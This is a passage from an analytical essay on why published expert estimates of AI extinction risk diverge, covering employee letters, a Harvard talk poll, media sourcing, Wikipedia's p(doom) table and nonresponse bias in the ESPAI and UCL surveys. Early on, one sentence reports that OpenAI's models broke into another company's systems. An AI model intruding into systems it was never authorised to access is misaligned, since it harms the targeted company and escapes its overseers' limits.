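*Pacing the Frontier* had a very different reception. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it, while Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman even said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If an employer's approval makes signing less risky, fewer people should hide their names. Consistent with this, about a quarter of the signers were anonymous, compared with nearly half in 2024. In February 2026, Engadget counted over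 450 signatures from Google and OpenAI staff on a letter urging their bosses to refuse certain military uses of AI, and about half of those were also anonymous. These are only three letters, on different subjects, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

The number of signers varies even more. In October 2025 a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and SiliconANGLE (2025) mentioned two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic among its signatories. Nine months later, 863 people from those two companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. Concern may well have grown, especially since OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its models had broken into another company's systems. But it can't have grown four-hundredfold, so most of the difference must come from the milder request in *Pacing the Frontier*, the employers' support and the organisers'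 efforts to reach staff.

Anthropic's higher share of signers is ambiguous in the same way. Its chief executive signed, which made signing safe for employees, but the company also attracts people who worry about AI. We can't tell from Trask's percentages how much each factor contributed.

Leaving a company makes it easier to speak publicly. Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* under his own name while he worked at Anthropic, but he gave a much starker public warning when he resigned in September. Former employees' statements may still not show what current employees really think, because people who resign over safety are likely to be more worried than the colleagues who stay. A high figure from a former employee could reflect new freedom to speak, the worry that made them leave, or both.

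Selection also happens earlier, when people choose a career. Imagine 200 equally knowledgeable graduates, half of whom put the risk at 5% and half at 30%, for a mean of 17.5%. If 50 of the calm graduates and 10 of the worried ones go on to build AI systems, the builders' mean is 9.2%. If 5 calm graduates and 20 worried ones go into safety research, the mean there is 25%. The two means differ by almost 16 points, although people in both fields are equally knowledgeable and nobody has changed their mind. Safety researchers also write about risk for a living, so publishing an estimate is easier for them.

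Career choice isn't part of speaker selection as defined by the identity, because it changes who belongs to the reference population. Even a perfect survey of AI researchers would reflect its effect. This matters when someone treats the average AI researcher as a neutral judge of the danger.

### The audience at Harvard

The Harvard audience whose anonymous answers were so far above ESPAI's was there for a book talk. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, describe the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares was also the speaker, presenting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the about 180 people who came, 89 answered an anonymous poll on their phones both before and after the event.

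Before the talk, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the equivalent question in ESPAI's 2023 wave. When asked about the exact wording of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, 93% of the audience agreed with it, compared with 70% of 1,001 US voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

Nobody in the audience at that talk had to defend a number in public, and attending took only an evening. Attendees were still far more worried than the AI researchers in ESPAI. Their prior familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with their estimates before the talk, which would make sense if people came because they were worried, regardless of how much they had read.

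The talk then raised the estimates further. The median moved to the 60–80% range and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates and 6 lowering them. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 went up and none went down. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, 2 went down and none went up, but that is too few people to conclude much from. Interested audiences can therefore differ from other people because of both who attends and what they hear.

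The poll also confirms that it is hard to infer someone's risk figure from their signature on the Statement. About 57% of the 89 people polled put the risk at 40% or more before the talk, while 93% agreed with the Statement, so at least 32 people agreed with it while giving a figure below 40%.

Self-selection can't explain the whole difference from ESPAI, however. This was a general audience, in which half worked outside academia, 13 were retired, and only 8 were faculty or academic researchers. More than two years had also passed since the 2023 wave, although ESPAI's median had risen only to 10% by December 2024.

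The questions also differed, because Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" and ESPAI did not. A person might think governments have an even chance of stepping in, and put the risk at 10% if they do and 50% if they don't. That person would answer 30% to ESPAI and 50% to Kestin and Soares.

The answer format may have shifted answers in the same direction. ESPAI's respondents typed in a number, while the audience chose from seven ranges. The middle range was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip". People who had no idea may have picked it, and the audience's average confidence was only 2.7 out of 5.

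Kestin and Soares would have needed answers to the same poll from people who were invited but stayed home to isolate the effect of choosing to attend. The voter poll is the nearest substitute. Agreement with the Statement differed by 23 points between the two surveys, but they were conducted almost three years apart.

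## How interviews and online lists choose whose figure is seen

Even when an expert is willing to state a figure, other people decide whether the public sees it. A producer or reporter picks a guest, the interviewer asks for a number, an editor puts it in a headline, and a volunteer copies it into an online list, such as the table in Wikipedia's article on P(doom). None of them is trying to find a typical expert, and their roles give them little reason to.

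Even mild preferences on their part can compound. In the earlier example of 1,000 experts, 900 calm ones at 5% and 100 alarmed ones at 50%, suppose all of them are willing to talk to a journalist. If an alarmed expert is twice as likely as a calm one to get through each of the four steps, alarmed experts are 16 times as likely to reach the list. They then make up 64% of it, and its mean is 33.8%, compared with 9.5% for all 1,000. The identity for the observed gap still holds if V = 1 means that an expert's figure reaches the list, but speaker selection then includes the choices of producers and editors as well as the experts' own.

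### Who gets the call

News coverage of AI draws on very few academics. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US, up to September 2019. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the 300 had none. Industry ties predicted mentions, but academic citation counts didn't. The 16% of scholars with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions, although companies may have hired academics who were already famous.

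Availability also affects which experts are quoted. Journalists told Reuters Institute researchers that they go back to people who speak well and have given usable quotes before, because finding new sources takes time and may not succeed. Some admitted to reworking quotes from other outlets' articles, so one appearance can lead to several more without anyone contacting the expert again.

People who run companies get even more attention. An earlier study, the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, found that 12% of the articles it examined mentioned Elon Musk. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined the New York Times from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology.

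These studies show that a small and unusual group supplies most of the expert comment, but not whether that group is more worried than its colleagues. None of them recorded what anyone thought about extinction, and the 2019 data predate the newspapers' interest in p(doom). Industry ties could push the average either way, since Yann LeCun was at Meta when he gave less than 0.01%, and Evan Hubinger, who gave a much higher figure, is at Anthropic.

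Reporters also want someone for each side of an argument. Climate coverage provides the best measurements of this. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared 386 prominent contrarians, who publicly reject the scientific consensus, with 386 of the most cited climate scientists. The result depended heavily on which outlets and people they counted:

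| Comparison | Which group appeared in more articles |
|---|---|
| Everyone, all outlets | Contrarians, by 49% |
| Everyone, 30 mainstream outlets | Contrarians, by 1% |
| Published researchers only, all outlets | About equal |
| Published researchers only, 30 mainstream outlets | Scientists, by 38% |

Mainstream outlets gave two groups of the same size the same attention, although only a few percent of working climate scientists hold the contrarian view. Petersen and colleagues suggest that journalists were trying to be balanced. In a follow-up, *Addendum*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) warn against reading the 49% as the effect of being a contrarian. Many of the contrarians were listed because they had spread their views in public, so finding that they were visible would be close to circular. A study comparing press coverage of well-known AI pessimists with coverage of ordinary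 machine learning researchers would have the same problem.

The climate numbers don't transfer to AI, which has no comparable consensus to oppose, but the habit of pairing opposites probably carries over. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, a story about Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.999999%, also gives LeCun's figure, so readers see both ends of the scale together. The earlier example had 400 sceptics at 1%, 500 experts at 10% and 100 alarmed ones at 60%. If a producer always booked one sceptic and one alarmed expert, the guests' mean would be 30.5%, compared with 11.4% for all 1,000. Viewers would never hear from the middle group, which is half the profession.

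The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political experts' predictions for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and found that the better-known experts tended to be less accurate. One explanation is that the media prefer confident people with one big idea. His finding may not apply to AI researchers, and nobody can score forecasts of extinction, so it isn't a reason to trust famous researchers less on this subject. But a preference for confident guests would favour someone who says 0% or 99.9% over someone who says "between 2% and 40%, depending on what you mean".

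### Getting a number out of a guest

An editor compiling a list of probabilities can't include an interview guest who never gives one. Scripps News quoted Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, on why an AI system would struggle to turn a design for a lethal virus into a working virus. That is a substantive argument for a lower risk, but it isn't a percentage, and Xing isn't in Wikipedia's table. Nate Soares, who told the same outlet that extinction was the most likely outcome, isn't in the table either.

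The format of the question can also exclude people. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* asked five experts for a yes or no, and three said no. Five people can't represent a field any better than eleven can, but this panel leans the opposite way from the lists. A "no" could mean 0.001% or 3%, so nobody can average it with the other figures.

Some interviewers set out to get a figure from their guests. At least four entries in Wikipedia's table come from *Doom Debates*, a programme on which Liron Shapira argues with guests about the end of the world. They are the computer scientist David Duvenaud and the AI researcher Andrew Critch, both at 85%, Vitalik Buterin at 12%, and the live streamer Destiny at 5%. Two episode titles, "Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)" and "Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End", advertise the figure. Such a programme can attract guests at both ends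 of the range, but only those willing to spend an hour or so on the subject.

Hosts can end up in the table themselves. Lex Fridman's 10% comes from an episode of his own podcast with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, who has no entry.

Interviewers sometimes supply the answer too. The table lists Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, at 10–90%. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book, includes the exchange that produced this range. The interviewer said his own figure was probably more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike replied that he would probably give that range too. Without that prompt, he might have given a narrower answer or declined to give one. The same page quotes Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind saying "like 20 percent or something", off the top of her head, when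 an interviewer asked how likely she personally was to die from AI before 2100.

### From a post to a table

Editors then have to fit an interview into a headline. In May 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reported Paul Christiano's estimate of the chance that AI would take over with many or most humans dead. On the same day, the Independent's headline said that he gave a 50% chance of "doom". Both figures came from Christiano, who gives different probabilities for different outcomes. Wikipedia's table cites the Independent and lists him at 50%, but an editor using the other headline could have listed him at 15%, the midpoint of the range.

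Jacob Coxon's resignation post of 8 September 2026 had over 110 million views on X by the next day, according to Axios. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". The attention on Coxon gave Hubinger's reply an audience it wouldn't have had a week earlier, even though nobody had invited him as a guest. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* cites a BBC count of more than 10 million views.

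The headlines appeared within a day. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the "more than". The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, left it out, which turned a lower bound into an estimate. The Los Angeles Times summary credited the figure to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", although it was Hubinger's personal view. Hubinger had also written in a follow-up that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* included this, but readers who saw only the percentage would have missed it.

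BBC Newsnight then put the number to someone more famous, asking Geoffrey Hinton that week about a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. International Business Times reports that he said yes when asked to confirm the phrasing. Hinton hadn't arrived at the figure, outcome and deadline on his own for the interview. Separate stories that week quoting Hubinger and Hinton could look like independent estimates that agree, even though Hinton was commenting on a number already in the news.

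Hubinger's entry in Wikipedia's table is ">10%", with a footnote that gives the ten-year limit and a reference to a CNBC story. The entry is accurate, but one line has no room for the follow-up about present models. Coxon, who started the episode, isn't in the table, and neither is Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic. Marks wrote that AI could cause human extinction or something similarly bad within the next few years, and that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Of the three people at one company who gave similar warnings that week, the table lists only Hubinger, the one who gave a percentage.

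### Auditing Wikipedia's table

The 29 November 2026 copy of the table has 39 entries. Two, for Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, are only "above 0%" and can't be averaged with the rest. The other 37 have a median of 20%, the same as for the eleven names in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, and a mean of 36.4%. These calculations use the midpoint of a range, the stated number for a bound such as ">90%" or "<1%", and 10–20% for Hinton.

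Many of the 37 aren't AI experts. They include the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the statistician Nate Silver, the former US competition regulator Lina Khan, two philosophers and the streamer. Roose had written a New York Times article in 2023 about the spread of p(doom) as a metric. A critic might expect these people to inflate the average, and removing them to bring it closer to the surveys.

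Deciding who counts as an AI researcher takes some judgement, so the table below uses a narrow group and a broad one. The narrow group has 15 people known mainly for technical work on AI or its safety: Bengio, Christiano, Critch, Duvenaud, Hendrycks, Hinton, Hubinger, Irving, Krueger, Leahy, LeCun, Legg, Leike, Tegmark and Yampolskiy. The broad group adds seven borderline cases: Amodei, Mann, Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Fridman, Aaronson and the pseudonymous developer 15.

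| Group | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a figure | 37 | 20% | 36.4% |
| AI researchers, narrow | 15 | 50% | 55.2% |
| AI researchers, broad | 22 | 50% | 48.1% |
| Everyone outside the broad group | 15 | 10% | 19.2% |

The journalists, investors and philosophers on the list have a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, almost exactly the same as the latest ESPAI respondents. The match is surely a coincidence, but it makes the researchers on the list look even more unusual. Restricting the list to researchers, roughly the profession that ESPAI surveyed, widens the gap between its median and ESPAI's from 10 percentage points to 40.

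The most likely reason is that the table's researchers are mostly people whom the public knows for their views on AI risk. According to the table's descriptions, at least eight of the narrow group have worked on AI safety, which is a small part of AI research. LeCun is the only one of the 15 below 10%, whereas about half of ESPAI's respondents were below that level. A speech recognition researcher who thinks the risk is 2% is unlikely to be interviewed about it, and her answer wouldn't make a headline if she were. A journalist or investor who is already famous for something else can get onto the list with an unremarkable figure. The numbers fit this explanation, but they don't prove that list editors or interviewers favoured high figures. The researchers also chose whether to speak, and some may have chosen their careers because they were worried about AI.

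The entries themselves need care:

- **Shane Legg, 5–50%.** The table dates this to 23 May 2025, but the co-founder of DeepMind said it in a written interview in 2011. The 2025 date is when somebody looked up the page. Legg's full answer was "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The question was about "badly done AI", so he may have been assuming that the AI was badly made.
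- **Holden Karnofsky, 10–90%.** This comes from a 2022 essay by the former head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy about a scenario in which someone develops transformative AI very soon. He wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. He was criticising overconfidence in other people, and never said that 10–90% was his own estimate. Taking the midpoint gives him a 50% that he didn't state.
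- **Grady Booch, about 0%.** The software engineer compared the probability to that of all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him. Readers can see what he meant, but the percentage is an editor's translation.
- **Yann LeCun, less than 0.01%.** The reference is TechRadar's story about Yampolskiy, which repeats the figure second-hand, and the date in the table is the date of that story.

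Nine of the 39 entries have no date, which matters because some people change their minds. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his figure was above 80%, up from about 20% two years before, so a list from 2021 would have put him near the middle.

Most of these problems barely move the overall median, which stays at 20% without Karnofsky, and also without the four guests of *Doom Debates*. But a single coding choice can shift it, because no one on the list falls between 20% and 27.5%. Using Hinton's own impression, coded at 50%, instead of his considered 10–20% moves the median of all 37 people to 27.5%, while the mean rises by only one point. The researchers' median depends on similar choices. Leike's 10–90%, counted as 50%, is the middle value in the narrow group, and counting it as 90% would raise that group's median from 50% to 75%.

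### What such a list is good for

These lists can be defended as records of what influential people said, since their compilers never claimed they were samples. Someone who wants to know how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees the danger needs his figure even if he isn't typical of AI researchers, because he makes decisions that they don't. Names also let readers compare a person's earlier and later statements. An anonymous survey would not show that Hendrycks's figure jumped from 20% to 80%.

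Wikipedia's editors can claim this defence fairly easily. The table gives no average, and its footnotes quote Karnofsky's remark in full and state the conditions attached to several other figures. The article also reports the criticism that p(doom) is too vague to be useful. Readers make the mistake when they scan the column and conclude that AI experts put the risk at about 20%, or 50%.

*If Anyone Builds It* quotes only people who had signed the Statement on AI Risk, so its page leaves out sceptics like LeCun. Of Hinton's figures, it gives only the one above 50%. Nine of those quoted give a number, with a median of 50% under the coding rule used above. The people quoted are more relevant than those Wikipedia's editors chose, with no streamers or journalists. The page also warns readers that people in Silicon Valley trade these numbers like baseball cards, and that a single probability hides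 whether someone thinks disaster is unavoidable or merely likely.

They then tell readers to take the numbers as "experts throughout the field reporting that we're facing a genuine emergency". Nine people chosen for their concern can't support that claim about the field. The page also cites ESPAI's 2022 wave, in which 48% of 738 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That survey is much better evidence for the claim, and its median answer was below 10%.

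## Who answers the anonymous surveys

About 85% of the researchers ESPAI's organisers reached in autumn 2023 didn't take the survey, and about 90% didn't in the latest wave. The anonymous average, like the public one, therefore comes from people who chose to take part, and their views may have influenced that choice.

Who chooses to answer a survey determines the respondent selection term in the identity for the observed gap. If ESPAI's latest mean of 18.3% were 5 points too high because worried researchers were more likely to answer, the eleven people who gave public estimates would be about 28 points above the profession instead of 23.

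### When silence biases an average

Whether someone answers an email survey depends partly on luck, such as how full their inbox is that morning. Survey statisticians therefore give each invited person a response propensity, p, which is the probability that they answer. People with a high p turn up more often among the respondents, so the survey mean is, on average, close to a mean weighted by p, or E(pA)/E(p). Subtracting the mean for everyone, E(A), gives the bias:

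**Nonresponse bias = Cov(p, A)/E(p)**

E(p) is the expected response rate. If everyone has the same p, the covariance is zero and so is the bias, even if p is only 10%. A high response rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the earlier population, 900 calm experts put the risk at 5% and 100 alarmed ones put it at 50%, so the true mean is 9.5%. If 57% of the calm experts and 90% of the alarmed ones answer, the response rate is 60%, but the survey mean is 11.7%.

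An early survey contains enough detail to apply the formula to real numbers. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) asked four groups about machines that could do most human jobs, including how likely such machines, once they existed, were to lead to an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Mean probability of catastrophe |
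|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |

Weighting each group's mean by the number who answered gives 17.0% (the paper's own pooled figure is 18%), while weighting by the number invited gives 11.9%. The difference of 5.1 points equals the covariance divided by the mean propensity, assuming that the people who answered in each group resembled the rest of their group. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the two most responsive groups attended, so those people knew who was writing to them. They may have replied out of familiarity rather than worry, but their groups were also the more worried ones, so their higher response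 rates still raised the pooled average.

A low response rate makes a survey's average more vulnerable to selection effects. In the correlation formula for selection, the square root is about 2.4 for ESPAI's 2023 wave, compared with 42 for the eleven public speakers. Answers to the general extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 points, so a correlation of 0.1 between opinion and answering would shift the survey mean by about 5.5 points. A correlation of 0.027, which could produce the entire public gap, would shift it by only about 1.5 points.

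The correlation can't be inferred from the response rate, however. In 2008 Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva published a meta-analysis of 59 studies with some way of estimating nonresponse bias, and found that a survey's response rate was a poor predictor of how biased its results were. A 15% response rate is therefore a reason to look for bias, but not evidence of it.

### How ESPAI recruits

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's publications at six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. After 1,607 emails bounced or failed, 18,459 working addresses remained, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The organisers compare this with an analysis of 199 online surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%.

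The organisers first offered $50 to a random 5% of the addresses and no payment to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everybody. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so $50 was quite generous. Payment attracts people who have no special interest in the subject, which should weaken any link between p and A.

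The ESPAI invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no risks, so researchers deciding whether to click would have had little idea that the survey asked about extinction. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by contrast, knew the subject before they came. Some ESPAI recipients could still have guessed that the survey covered risk, because the emails carried some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier waves, which had received a lot of press coverage.

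### What the checks rule out

About 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey, and respondents answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. So hardly anyone who had started answering left on seeing a question about extinction, as sceptics are commonly suspected of doing. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5% even in the worst case, where the people who dropped out and those who skipped the later extinction question were exactly the least worried.

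A larger group, about 15% of those who looked at the questions (roughly 490 people), left without answering any. They could see only three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all 490 put the risk below 10%, and 40% of the actual respondents put it at 10% or more, then 34% of the combined group would put it at 10% or more. This calculation excludes the roughly 15,000 people who never looked at the questions.

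To learn about nonrespondents, the organisers looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Some groups were clearly less likely to respond:

| Group | Response, relative to the base rate | Answers from those who did respond |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% | Median risk of 5%, the same as academics |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
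| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | No significant difference in when they expected human-level AI |
| People in Asia | 84% | Median risk of 10% among those who studied there, against 5% for North America and Europe |

In the journal version of the paper, Grace and colleagues write that most groups responded at similar rates. This is slightly generous, since three groups were more than 30% less likely to respond than average.

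Differences in response rates change an average only if the groups also give different answers. Women made up around a tenth of respondents, and correcting for their lower response rate would raise that to about 15%. If their mean estimate were 5 points below men's, the correction would lower the overall mean by a quarter of a point. Correcting for the response rate of people who had studied in Asia would raise the mean, since those respondents gave higher figures.

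Such corrections can account for differences between groups but not within them. Industry researchers who answered had the same median as academics who answered. But an unworried engineer who deleted the email and a worried one who replied both count as industry, and their public profiles list their employers and citations but don't show how worried they are.

Grace also wanted to know whether people from the AI safety community were heavily overrepresented in the survey. Asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal", an option described as having a particular interest in the topic. Nearly everyone who works on existential risk would presumably choose that option, so they can't be much more than a tenth of respondents. If they were exactly a tenth, with a mean estimate of 50%, and everyone else had a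 mean of 12.5%, the survey mean would be 16.25%, about what ESPAI found. Even if the safety group were five times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true mean would be 13.3%, only about three points lower.

Grace looked at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". Their median estimate of the extinction risk was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey to raise the alarm about it, so this is good evidence that enthusiasts aren't the source of the 5%. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%, but it isn't clear whether thinking about the subject made them more worried or the reverse.

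This check can miss a large change in the share of high answers, because many people answer exactly 5% and a median in the middle of identical answers can stay the same while that share changes. The cluster at 5% is also why the median doesn't change in Grace's worst case. Nor does the check rule out selection among people with little interest. Some may have thought little about superhuman machines because the idea seemed silly to them, and ignored a survey on the future of AI for the same reason.

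The organisers' names could also have attracted particular kinds of respondents. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different affiliations and logos, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and MIRI, and noticed no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment. Even a careful experiment would have needed to compare answers too, because a MIRI logo could attract fifty worried researchers and put off fifty sceptics without changing the response rate. The 2016 wave is somewhat more reassuring because it had a slightly higher response rate and the same 5% median when MIRI and AI Impacts were less well known.

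### The wave published in 2026

Response was lower in the December 2024 wave. The 1,580 respondents in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* amount to 8% of the 19,874 addresses on the mailing list. SMARTmania reports that about a tenth of those contacted responded, which would agree with the 8% figure if a fair number of addresses were dead. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 wave was much larger.

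Grace reports that the organisers of this wave gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could quickly say why, and twelve did. Two said that, among other reasons, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Grace thinks objections of this kind might account for about 10% of nonrespondents, and that even this is probably too high.

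At a 10% response rate, such objectors would make up 9% of everyone invited. If none of them put the risk at 10% or more, and all the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 10% would fall from the latest wave's 51% to about 46%. If two in twelve nonrespondents were such objectors, it would fall to 43%. But the twelve people who answered a question about not responding are unlikely to be typical nonrespondents. Grace also points out that people who say they have no time might have found some if they had been more worried.

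The other check looked for signs that respondents recognised Grace, one of the organisers. Four mentioned her first name in their written comments, and two of those said they were familiar with her. That's very few, but people who recognise an organiser rarely have a reason to mention it.

Neither check explains why the median doubled from 5% to 10% between the two waves. Researchers may have become more worried after another year of rapid progress. But the response rate also fell by about a third, so the people who answered may have been a more worried subset. ESPAI draws up a new list of authors each time and doesn't report how individuals' answers changed, so the two medians aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

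### People who refused

Scientific American spoke to some of the researchers invited to take part in ESPAI in 2023. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, objecting to "baseless speculation about human extinction". Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

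If Dietterich would have given a low figure, his refusal to answer the survey raised the average slightly. Mitchell's reason for not answering was unrelated to the size of the risk. Van Erven criticized the survey but answered it, so the data include at least one of its critics.

Mitchell suspected that senior people with crowded inboxes would be underrepresented, and the lower response rate among highly cited researchers suggests she was right. She also complained that ESPAI doesn't invite authors from the leading AI ethics conferences. That problem concerns the choice of reference population, and it would remain even if everyone invited had answered.

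The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. He had been a keynote speaker at one of the conferences whose participants they surveyed. Their invitation letter asked people to answer even if they thought the exercise was misguided. Dreyfus replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and called it a waste of time.

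Müller and Bostrom worried that others had stayed silent for the same reason, so they picked 28 nonrespondents at random, 11 from Dreyfus's conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to reply. Three did. The two highly cited authors' median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 25 years earlier than their group's. The conference participant's date was 55 years later than the conference group's median but 9 years earlier than its mean, which a few very distant dates had pulled up.

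Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expected human-level AI later, but warned that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. They compared the three nonrespondents who eventually replied with the original respondents only on timelines, not on the probability of catastrophe. Someone who expects human-level AI early may think that it will go well, so the comparison is weak evidence about bias in the risk figures. Views like Dreyfus's would be most likely among the other 25 people, who did not reply even when pressed personally.

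Paying people more might work better than pressuring them to respond. Grace suggests paying some invitees much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the organisers chose these invitees at random, and more of them responded and gave lower risk figures, that would be direct evidence that the usual respondents are more worried than invitees as a whole.

### Objections to the questions

Some of the criticism is about ESPAI's questions, which could distort A even if everyone answered. Dietterich objected that some questions told respondents to assume that AI able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist. He is right about the question on AI's long-run impact, in which respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. But the questions specifically about extinction or disempowerment don't include that assumption.

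Assuming that human-level AI exists doesn't appear to have inflated the answers. In 2023 the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question, although both medians were 5%. If an AI catastrophe requires human-level AI, the assumption should make catastrophe more likely. The question formats probably explain much of the difference. Dividing 100% among five outcomes reminds people of the alternatives to the worst one, whereas a question about extinction alone focuses their attention on it. This partly supports the critics, since a question's format can affect the answers regardless of its assumptions.

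Framing can have far larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The low answers came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, nobody has observed this effect again. She also doubts that ESPAI's respondents wrote 5% when they meant a tiny fraction of a percent, because they would more naturally have rounded that to 0% or 1%.

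O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London reject the approach more broadly in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They argue that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that its questions reveal little about researchers' uncertainty and leave no room for other ways of framing risk. Grace replies that every AI policy already depends on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever makes the decision. That is a reasonable defence of asking for probabilities, but it doesn't establish whether the respondents are representative.

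Critics also note that some of ESPAI's funding comes from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has AI risk as one of its priorities. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. She adds that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias and then introduce it on purpose.

### Why a worry is not a probability

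The UCL team ran its own survey in June and July 2024. They collected the names of people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020 and emailed a random 99,516 of them, with two reminders and no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished, and the team kept 4,260 of those for analysis, about 4.3% of the people invited. Grace notes that the team doesn't appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, but they acknowledge that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

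Survey respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of giving probabilities. Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 3.4% named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%). Karanam, who did most of the sorting of these answers, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about it.

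This 3% and the 40% or so of ESPAI respondents who give at least a 10% chance of something like extinction can both be accurate, because UCL respondents had to choose a single worry. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% and is certain that AI is already spreading misinformation might well write "misinformation". She would count towards ESPAI's 40% but not UCL's 3%. In principle, all of the 3,718 could put the risk at 10% or more, or all could put it below 10%, since someone might name extinction as their main worry at 1% because the stakes are so high.

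ESPAI's results suggest that this combination of views is common. In the 2023 survey, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information. Researchers can also be optimistic about AI overall and still see a non-negligible risk of catastrophe. The UCL team found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In ESPAI, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

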